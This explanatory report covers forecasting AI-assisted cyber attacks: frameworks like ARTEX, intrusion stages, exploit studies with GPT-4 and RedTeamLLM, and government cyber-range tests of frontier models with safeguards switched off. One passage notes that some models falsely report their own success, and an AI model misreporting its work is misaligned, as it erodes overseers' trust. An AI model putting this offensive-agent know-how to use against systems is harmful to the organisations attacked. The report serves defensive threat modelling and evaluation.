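# Forecasting AI-assisted cyber attacks from agent projects that already exist

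## What is a near-term threat model, and why base it on software that already exists?

In November 2026 the British and American cyber security agencies warned organisations about intruders who use AI software that anyone can download. The programs plan and carry out parts of a break-in with little human direction, and developers wrote many of them so that companies could test their own defences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave its warning on 24 November in a blog post, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Six days later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an alert of its own, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).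 On 5 December came the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), in which the bureau treats the best-known of these programs, ARTEX, as one example of a broader shift. ("Super intelligence" is the phrase American agencies now use where others write "AI".)

A company deciding what to repair or replace needs to consider the attacks it may face over the next few years as well as those already happening. Security analysts try to describe both in a near-term threat model. A threat model is a structured statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which weaknesses they would use. For a regional hospital, it might name criminal gangs that want a ransom, can buy stolen passwords, and would look for an old server that still accepts them. A near-term forecast is a judgement about how attackers' abilities and behaviour will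 change over roughly the next one to three years. A near-term threat model combines the two, so the hospital's would cover the attacks it might face in 2028 as well as those it might face today.

The agencies largely agree on which parts of the model AI alters. In its annual review and in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. CISA adds that the new tools don't change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they target. If both are right, much of an older threat model still holds, but it needs new estimates of how many organisations attackers can target at once and how quickly. The list of possible attackers also needs revision, because software that handles the technical work lets people carry out attacks they could not have managed themselves.

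### Agents, frameworks and flaws

An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it plan, use software tools, read the results and continue. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) lists three abilities that separate an agent from an ordinary chatbot: operating tools such as scanners and browsers, keeping a plan in memory and revising it over many steps, and taking actions that affect real systems. For example, a chatbot can explain how testers usually examine a website, while an agent can run the examination, read the output and choose what to try next.

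A framework is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide up work. The two improve separately, which matters for forecasting. ARTEX has no model of its own, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Its operator connects it to an outside one, which may be a commercial service or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A framework can therefore become more capable when its operator switches to a newer model, even if nobody has updated the framework for a year.

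Many of these frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Red teaming is a wider exercise of this kind in which the testers imitate a particular adversary. The UK and US agencies use the term agentic offensive framework for a framework that automates stages of an intrusion. The term describes what the software does, and a hired tester and a thief may use the same program. Uplift is analysts' term for how much more an attacker can do with the tool than without it.

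A vulnerability is a flaw in a system or process, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet. Once the vendor issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, and attackers must find systems whose owners have not installed the update. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC observed that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and it expected AI to shorten it further.

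Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the known ways attackers work, from broad aims to specific habits. Getting into a network is a tactic, tricking a helpdesk into resetting a password is a technique, and one gang's practice of calling late on a Friday while posing as a new employee is a procedure. Defenders keep public catalogues of TTPs, so when an agency says that AI has not changed them, other analysts can check the claim entry by entry.

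### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into a computer network takes a series of smaller steps. The FBI sorts ARTEX activity into stages that fit most intrusions, whether a person or software carries them out.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, studying the target from outside to learn which systems face the internet and what software they run. The attacker then gains initial access through a flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. That way in may close at any moment, so the attacker next sets up a foothold, a means of getting back in. The first account an intruder controls seldom has many rights, so the intruder tries to gain an administrator's powers, a step known as privilege escalation. The intruder then does reconnaissance on the internal network and moves from one machine to another (lateral movement) to reach valuable data or systems. The last step is to carry out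 the purpose of the attack, such as copying data out (exfiltration), locking files for ransom or stopping a service. In practice the order is loose, and the intruder may return to reconnaissance after reaching each new machine.

How useful an ability is to an attacker depends on the stages before and after it. Koch's example is Copy Fail, a 2026 Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The flaw is useless to an attacker without access to the machine, but one who already has a foothold may be able to use it to take over the entire network, so anything that makes initial access easier also makes Copy Fail more dangerous. Koch calls the general effect of agents attack compression, a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that one or more steps require. The argument doesn't depend on agents inventing new kinds of attack, but it does assume that a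 bottleneck at the next stage won't cancel the savings from the previous one. Testing that assumption requires evidence about whole intrusions.

### Why one to three years

The horizon suits the people who have to act on the forecast. Organisations commonly set security budgets annually, and replacing an old system or changing a supplier can take more than a year. A forecast for next month comes too late to influence these decisions, and a forecast for 2036 depends on models that nobody has built. The NCSC linked its own forecast to spending in November 2026, when it predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

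Koch divides the period more finely and recommends different work for each part. For the first six months, Koch forecasts better phishing (deceptive messages) and faster use of published flaws, and advises urgent patching, stronger sign-in and working backups. Between six and eighteen months, Koch expects agents to take over more of the reconnaissance and help combine flaws, and recommends that firms control the accounts used by software rather than people. From eighteen to thirty-six months, Koch expects criminals to sell the whole workflow as a service, and the recommended defences include continuous testing and rehearsed recovery. Koch acknowledges that the later forecasts are more speculative, but the defences they call for take the longest to build.

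A second reason for the horizon is that most of what attackers will use in that time already exists in some form. In 2025 the NCSC expected AI to improve existing TTPs up to 2027 and thought entirely new kinds of threat less likely. The agency's 2026 review reached the same conclusion, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects attackers to use AI against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale by 2028. That technology is already in use, and its owners can count how much of it they have.

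The phrase "in some form" matters because tools change quickly. ARTEX became public only in July 2026 and was the subject of an FBI notice four months later, so a forecast from that spring that listed tools by name would have missed it. A forecast about the type of tool would have fared better. The NCSC made much the same point in a remark Martin quotes, that "different tools come and go". The expectation that attacks will exploit old flaws also has exceptions. ABC News reported that governments and companies had just spent a week on urgent updates after researchers working with AI found two critical flaws in a programming language on which 70% of websites depend. The NCSC had written in 2025 that "Technical surprise is likely", which allows for discoveries like this.

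### The case for starting from existing projects

An analyst forecasting what attackers will be able to do could start from an imagined future system, the record of past incidents, or software that is already public. Public software has three practical advantages. Anyone with the skill can inspect it to see which stages of an attack it automates and which it leaves to the operator. Its publication history shows when each version was released. A tester can also run it against a practice network, record where it fails, and run it again six months later with a better model.

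If an analyst bases a threat model on an imagined AI that can enter any network unseen, no observation short of a catastrophe can test that assumption. Defenders can't plan against the AI either, because the analyst hasn't said how it gets in. Imagination is still useful for long-range forecasts, where surprises are most likely, but it is a poor starting point because two analysts with different intuitions have no shared evidence to examine.

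Incidents are better evidence in one respect, because they involve real attackers and victims, but they arrive late. The FBI says malicious use of ARTEX had begun by August 2026. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, and the FBI issued its notice on 13 November. Anyone who waited for that notice would have started about three months behind the attackers. Reading the code in July would have given them a few weeks' warning at best.

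Incident reports also give little detail. CISA writes of "numerous incidents" in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, but doesn't say how many there were or describe any of them. That is enough to establish that the problem is real and widespread, but not how many attempts failed, which stages the software handled, or whether the same people would have got in without it. Victims have reasons to say little, and investigators often have to infer from the speed of an intrusion that an agent was involved, so they may mistake a slow, careful agent for a human.

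Public projects don't show what states and criminal groups keep private, so they are best treated as a minimum estimate of what attackers can do. If a free program can do something in a fair test, a well-funded attacker can presumably do at least as much. The failure of every public project at a task is much weaker evidence that no attacker can do it.

### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments about AI and hacking often go wrong because one person is talking about what a model did in a laboratory and another about what happens to companies. These arguments involve four separate questions, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

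| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be done? | A controlled test of the agent | Whether anyone outside the test has the tool or the model |
| Can others obtain it? | Release records, surviving copies, running costs | Whether attackers want it |
| Do attackers use it? | Investigations of real incidents | Whether the attack succeeded, and whether AI made the difference |
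| Does it work against defended targets? | Tests with active defenders; incidents, including failed ones, where the defences are on record | How long the answer will hold as both sides adapt |

An AI ability can exist without being available to criminals. A laboratory may, for example, have a model that can break into difficult networks and never release it. The FBI found that copies of ARTEX, adapted versions and a commercial edition remained available after the original was gone. The agencies' reports leave little doubt that ARTEX has also been used.

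Whether the frameworks work against defended targets is much less clear. The NCSC wrote, in a passage that Martin quotes, that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen, and that the tools make enough noise for defenders to spot them easily, at least for now. The FBI also records attempts at lateral movement that security software on the machines blocked. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. An organisation that blocks an automated attack has little reason to report it, so the agencies mostly see cases in which something had already gone wrong.

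"Defended" is also harder to define than it used to be. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports a point made by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, that an alert may take seconds while the decision to switch off a production system takes an hour. A firm with excellent detection but nobody authorised to act on it is barely defended against a fast intruder. The FBI similarly warns that periodic penetration tests measure resilience only against attacks at human speed.

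An attack that works in a test can fail against a real company. Suppose a researcher publishes an agent that, on a practice network of ten machines, gets from a known vulnerability in a customer portal to the main database in forty minutes. Others repeat the test and get the same result, so the attack is possible. An insurance company runs the same portal, but it installed the fix last week, the portal's account can read only a small part of the database, and the engineer on call has standing permission to disconnect the portal. When a criminal points the agent at the insurer, several thousand requests fail, one alert goes off, and the engineer disconnects the portal. The test result was accurate, but the practice network had no fix installed, no limits on the account and no engineer.

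The criminal, meanwhile, has spent very little. According to Zorz, Roth's larger point is that skilled intruders used to be scarce and so focused on valuable targets, whereas cheap computing lets an agent give everybody the same scrutiny. Suppose the criminal runs the agent against 400 firms with the same portal and gets into six that had put off the update. The criminal would have six stolen databases, even though a 1.5% success rate would look poor in a laboratory report.

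## What can a public agent project prove about attackers' abilities?

An analyst who downloads a public framework has only part of what an attacker would use. The software's performance depends on a language model, which the download usually doesn't include, and on the systems the operator can reach.

### The parts of a framework

Most of these projects have four parts: a language model (or a connection to one), a loop that plans and acts, a set of security tools, and some form of memory. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the loop runs until the model proposes no further actions or the operator stops it.

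The tools are mostly the scanners, browsers and scripts that human testers have used for years. In the November post that Martin quotes, the NCSC wrote that these tools give a typical attacker "no new capability", but it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an article published the same month by the security consultancy TrustedSec, helps reconcile the two statements. A scanner produces a long list of possible weaknesses, and a human tester has time to follow up only some of them. An agent can follow up the rest, adjusting its requests based on the responses, but it can also spend a lot of money investigating a false alarm.

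Frameworks need memory because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long intrusion produces far more than that. Some frameworks summarise each tool's output or keep notes. Others divide the job among several agents, so each has less to track. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Italy's national cybersecurity agency described one attack system with six agents. One agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while the other five did the work, from gathering information to keeping a foothold.

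TrustedSec attributes a successful attack to the model's reasoning, the framework's tools and record of progress, and the deployment's access, such as a server the agent can reach or a password that still works. A change in any of these can change the outcome. For example, the same ARTEX code is much more dangerous to a company when its operator has a supplier's stolen password.

A researcher can find out how much each part of an agent matters by changing that part and keeping the rest the same. A 2024 study did this by changing the model, and a 2025 study did it by changing part of the framework.

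### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois built a simple agent with 91 lines of code. They tested it on 15 published vulnerabilities in real software, which they reproduced on isolated machines. The agent gave the model a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a way to run programs, along with the public description of each flaw. Such descriptions often don't include how to exploit the flaw.

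With GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. The researchers also ran it with GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, and it exploited none of the flaws with any of them. Since the framework stayed the same, the model must have made the difference. Two widely used vulnerability scanners also scored zero, but that comparison is less informative because the researchers couldn't run the scanners on several of the flaws.

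The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if the agent succeeded at least once in five attempts. On a single attempt, it succeeded 40% of the time. The two figures are roughly consistent, since five attempts at 40% each would give about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if a defender blocks the source after the first attempt. Fang and colleagues put the average cost at $3.52 per attempt, or $8.80 per success at the 40% rate. They estimated that a human expert would cost $25, but they assumed half an hour's work at $50 an hour and didn't time any experts.

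When the researchers withheld the descriptions, the agent's success rate fell to 7%, or one of the 15 flaws. They concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but their figures suggest that the descriptions helped with both. Without them, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five. It also tended to try variations of one type of attack without going back to consider other types. The researchers thought that better planning, or a team of agents each trying a different approach, might improve the result.

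With only 15 flaws in the sample, the success rates are imprecise. By a standard formula, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true success rates that fit the result) runs from 62% to 96% with descriptions and from 1% to 30% without them. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The 87% can't serve as an estimate for software in general, because the sample included only flaws in open-source software that the researchers could reproduce. Memorised answers are a lesser concern, because 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those 11.

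In 2024, the gap suggested that organisations slow to install fixes faced the more immediate danger. An agent could turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack for a few dollars, but it could rarely find a flaw itself. Forecasters could reasonably predict faster exploitation of known vulnerabilities, but they had little basis for assuming that agents would remain poor at finding new ones, since the researchers had already pointed to weaknesses in their own design that others could fix.

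A follow-up study from the same group soon overcame that limit, using teams of agents to exploit flaws that nobody had yet disclosed, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced that two models had solved its hardest practice network, in which nobody had planted a flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, responded the same day with a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Open-weight models have improved too. All eight tested in 2024 scored zero, but by November 2026 the NCSC was citing "cheap, capable open models" as one reason attacks had become less expensive.

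### Why a claim needs a model and a date

In early 2024 the Illinois agent could exploit known vulnerabilities with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5. What today's frameworks can do also depends on the model they run. The FBI reports that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, are the most common in the copies of ARTEX that attackers control. An analyst may therefore overestimate current attacks by testing ARTEX with a much stronger model, or underestimate them by testing it with last year's model.

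An assessment also needs a date because an agent's failure applies only to the models available at the time. If an agent exploits a flaw in a fair test, the result remains proof that the task is possible, although the system's owner may later fix the flaw or the model's provider may block such requests.

A careful summary of the Illinois result would therefore be that GPT-4, running in a simple agent in early 2024, exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions and five attempts at each. These conditions matter because the success rate was 40% with one attempt, 7% without the descriptions, and zero with the other models tested.

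Knowing which model attackers use isn't enough to judge their abilities, because the software around it also makes a difference. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes an earlier study of websites, also from Illinois, in which GPT-4 agents did far worse when researchers removed their reference documents or detailed instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects the surrounding software to matter more as more attackers ask models for help with the same techniques. It thinks the most dangerous attackers will stand out by the systems they build to link the stages of an attack together.

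### RedTeamLLM

*RedTeamLLM* (Challita and Parrend, 2025) offers some evidence of how much the framework contributes. Challita and Parrend, of the French engineering school EPITA, presented their framework as a proof of concept for what agents can do in an attack. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on five deliberately vulnerable practice machines, all from the easy category of a public collection.

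The baseline is PentestGPT, an earlier framework that another group had already tested on the same machines with two different models. Each system's score is the number of steps it completed from a written solution.

| Practice machine | RedTeamLLM with GPT-4o | PentestGPT with GPT-4o | PentestGPT with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| WestWild | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| CTF4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
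| Sar | 6 | similar or fewer | 7 |
| CewlKid | 2 | similar or fewer | 4 |

RedTeamLLM came first on three machines, and PentestGPT with Llama, Meta's open-weight model, came first on the other two. Challita and Parrend correctly describe the largest lead as 300%, but this was four steps against one. The fairest comparison is between the two systems that used GPT-4o, because only the framework differs. In that comparison, RedTeamLLM did at least about as well on every machine. Neither model was consistently better with PentestGPT, since Llama did better on Victim1 and GPT-4o did better on CTF4.

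The researchers also tested RedTeamLLM without its reasoning component, which makes a separate call to the model before each action to analyse the last result and plan what to do next. They ran the agent five times with this component and five times without it on every machine, and compared the best run from each set. With the component, the agent got further on four of the five machines, and on two of these it completed four steps instead of one. The component made no difference on CewlKid.

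Reasoning also usually reduced the number of tool calls (individual requests to run something in the terminal). The agent made between 37% and 68% fewer on four machines, but almost four times as many on CTF4, where its result was slightly better. Without the reasoning step, the agent often got stuck on the same ideas, switched strategy between runs or stopped to ask for permission. A framework can evidently change the results a great deal even when the model stays the same. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the best of five runs may partly reflect luck. The effect may also be smaller today, since many newer models reason at length before acting, even when no framework tells them to.

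Removing the reasoning step tested only a small part of the design. RedTeamLLM's most distinctive features are a planner that breaks a task into smaller and smaller subtasks, a corrector that revises the plan after a failure, and a memory that stores lessons from earlier runs. The researchers wrote code for all three, but they considered it less mature and didn't evaluate it. The results therefore come from a simpler system that reasons, acts and summarises.

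The test was also easy. Nobody was defending the practice machines, and solutions to exercises like these are often public, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training. The study does prove that by 2025 two researchers with an ordinary laptop and a commercial model could automate several steps of an easy hacking exercise. The agent is a research prototype, and the paper contains no evidence that criminals have used it.

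### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

Analysts usually find a new project long before anyone has tested it properly, and the first thing they can read is the developer's description. This is good evidence of what the developer meant to build and which stages of an attack the software attempts, but weak evidence that any of it works. If Challita and Parrend had published only their architecture, readers might have assumed that the agent's memory improved its performance. Descriptions are also a poor guide to how people will use the software. ARTEX's developer, for example, said it was for authorised testing within defined limits.

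A project's popularity becomes visible next. Users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can mark a project with a star, and the FBI estimates that ARTEX collected between 1,500 and 2,000 stars in ten weeks. Stars show interest, but giving one takes a single click, and students and defenders do it as well as attackers. Working installations are a better sign of uptake. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet, each of which somebody had to set up. The count doesn't show how many belonged to attackers or how many had been used to break into anything.

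Attackers can have the software without being able to use it. Ian Gray of the threat intelligence company Flashpoint told Otto that the frameworks are free but criminals are still working out how to run them. Flashpoint has seen people on Russian-language forums asking for tutors and offering to work unpaid to learn. Gray is watching for services that run the frameworks for paying customers, which would make that lack of skill matter much less.

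A demonstration, such as a recording of an agent breaking into a practice machine, is stronger evidence because it shows that the software worked at least once. That is enough to refute a claim that no agent can do the task. But the developer chooses what to publish, and the recording may be the only success in forty attempts, so it doesn't show how often the agent succeeds.

A reported benchmark includes failures, so it can be used to estimate how often an agent succeeds at a particular set of tasks, but the result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects the best scores that agents had achieved by February 2026. The best score was 55% on one set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, and 22% on another. It was 12.5%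 on CVE-bench, which, like the Illinois study, uses published flaws in real software. Newer models have made these scores out of date, but the differences between them are a reason to check which test a percentage came from. Zhuo and colleagues also found that the benchmarks left out important parts of an attack, including combining several exploits and controlling machines after the break-in, so a high score can't establish that an agent could complete a whole intrusion.

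The strongest evidence a project can have is an independent repeat of its benchmark, because most developers run their own benchmarks and have an interest in the result. The PentestGPT scores in the RedTeamLLM comparison came from people who hadn't built PentestGPT, so those scores deserve more trust than the ones for RedTeamLLM itself.

Outsiders can repeat a test only if they have everything that went into it. Fang and colleagues left their prompt (the written instructions to the model) out of the paper at OpenAI's request, but offered it to researchers who asked for it. They suspected the prompt was the main reason their agent did much better than another group's, so anyone who rebuilt the agent from the paper alone might get a much lower score, which wouldn't show that the original result was wrong. Challita and Parrend released their code, which makes their results easier to check but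 also lets attackers download the framework.

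## What do controlled hacking tests add?

An agent's developer decides which tasks to report and can leave out the failures. In a controlled test, outsiders make those decisions. They run the agent on a cyber range, a simulated network with the kinds of machines, accounts and software found in a company. Every model can start from the same point, and testers can repeat the exercise as often as their budget allows because a successful attack harms nobody.

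### Why a sequence of steps is harder

The Illinois researchers tested one flaw at a time. On a range, an agent has to complete many steps in a row, and a failure at any of them can end the attack, so a small gain in reliability can greatly increase its chance of finishing. An agent that completed each of 32 steps 95% of the time would finish 19% of its attempts (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 98% per step, it would finish 52%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents can go back and try again, and some steps are much harder than others.

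In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's newly announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an attack on a whole simulated network in three of ten attempts. A forecaster who had seen only the puzzle score would probably have expected it to complete the network attack more often.

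Testers can also run an attack repeatedly on a range to measure the success rate and cost of the whole attack. They can compare models by running them all with the same surrounding software.

### The Last Ones

AISI calls the network in that test The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The designers planted a weak route for the model to find. The model also starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could get in from outside.

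Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was the best model at the start of 2026. It averaged 16 steps over ten runs, half the total, and never reached the end. AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that a run of that length cost about $85 at advertised prices. An expert would finish all the steps in 20 hours, which would cost $1,000 at the $50 an hour that the Illinois researchers assumed.

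Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, so the other seven runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Most of Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three complete runs.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few runs, the improvement from three to six could be partly luck. By the formula used for the Illinois results, the 95% confidence interval is 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. Another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, provided better evidence of progress. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of that network,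 but in May the newer version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute saw this as a sign that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models. That matters for a threat model because a company can restrict access to its own model but can't stop a competitor from building an equally capable one.

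AISI concluded from the April test only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The Last Ones had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore wouldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

### Cheaper models on the same network

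Criminals can't count on access to the newest closed models, so AISI also ran The Last Ones with two Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the strongest models even when it was new.

AISI combined these results with those from its shorter tasks and estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked a hacking skill needed for the next step or because it had lost track of a long plan.

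A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one with Opus. If all 70 stall at the same step, the attacker is no better off, so low prices help most with tasks the cheaper model can already do. On the shorter tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

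On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, discusses that assessment and concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. The paper adds that Kimi K3's overall score depends on a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

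### Zero Energy

By then AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

This time the designers planted no route through the network. They followed standard defensive practice and had experts review its security. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to know whether a model could find a way through such a network by itself. A planted flaw guarantees that a solution exists, and a model may benefit from that even if nobody tells it where to look. On Zero Energy, a model could succeed only by finding something the designers had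 missed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

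| AISI's report | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
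| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the confidence interval for the true success rate starts at 76%, above the 60% that the newer Mythos Preview achieved on an easier network. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The figures of five hours and $50 that news reports often gave come from the single fastest run.

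Some reports also contrasted those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the same network.

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its cyber ranges before. Much of the NCSC's forecasting assumes that AI will mostly speed up known techniques. The result doesn't refute that assumption, because building a tool for one network falls far short of inventing a new kind of attack. But it is a reason to check the assumption more often.

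AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets. The results are much more direct evidence of the second ability than of the first, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

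### Which conditions helped the models, and which didn't

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse such work. The test therefore measured what the models could do without them, and a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would have got less help. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI tightened the safeguards before release and vets people who want broader access. The result applies more directly to an attacker with an unrestricted model, and open-weight developers may eventually supply one as capable. However, AISI warns that the four-to-seven-month gap it measured between open and closed models in July doesn't show whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in the spring.

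The lack of a security team probably helped the models even more. Zero Energy had automated defences, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time to notice the attack. The NCSC has so far found AI-driven attacks noisy, and a range without human defenders can't show whether the Astra models are any quieter.

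A setup mistake also helped the models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI says the models in effect began as an intruder who already had a foothold. So Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, is mainly evidence about the later stages of an intrusion. AISI plans to separate the stages in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

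Other conditions made the test harder for the models. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a product's documentation or download a tool. The network had no employees to deceive, which ruled out one of the most common ways into a real company. Its small size had mixed effects, as Thesis9 notes, because fewer systems offer fewer ways in but are also easier to get around. AISI believes the models can probably do more than the test showed.

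The models succeeded despite the handicaps, which strengthens the evidence that these attacks are possible. But the handicaps don't make up for the lack of defenders, because success on an unwatched network can't show whether an attack would work while defenders were responding to it.

Despite these limits, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" in its post on 1 December and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, KBY Technologies reports. This advice is mostly about keeping intruders out, the stage that Zero Energy largely skipped. It is a sensible response to the test, because defenders have more reason to deny attackers a foothold if a model can use one to take over a network.

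### Eighteen models against one network

AISI has published Zero Energy results for only three models, all from OpenAI. In August, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that does cyber security work for the US government, published a broader comparison, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It tested 18 American and Chinese models on a network run with Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. The firm tested each model with and without a stolen employee login, and repeated both tests to allow for variation between runs. It scored the models from the network's logs, which is a useful precaution because models' own reports of success are sometimes false.

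Only Claude Mythos could complete the whole attack reliably. With the stolen login, it gained administrator-level control in every attempt, and it was the only model to succeed from outside without a login. Three more models, Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2, reached full control at least once under some conditions. About two-thirds of the 18 models could reliably get into the network without a login, though most of them then stalled. AISI's ranges don't provide this kind of evidence about initial access.

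The firm also asked the models to find flaws in compiled software without its source code. Nearly all of them did well on a small program in which the testers had planted a flaw. Only Anthropic's strongest models found a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, and only Mythos could exploit it. This difference supports AISI's decision to stop planting routes, because a test with planted flaws would have made the models look almost equal.

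Booz Allen's overall ranking needs more caution. The firm averages each model's score for finding flaws with its score for progress through the network. Here are five of the results:

| Model | Finding flaws | Progress through the network | Overall | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Lateral movement |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement |
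| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
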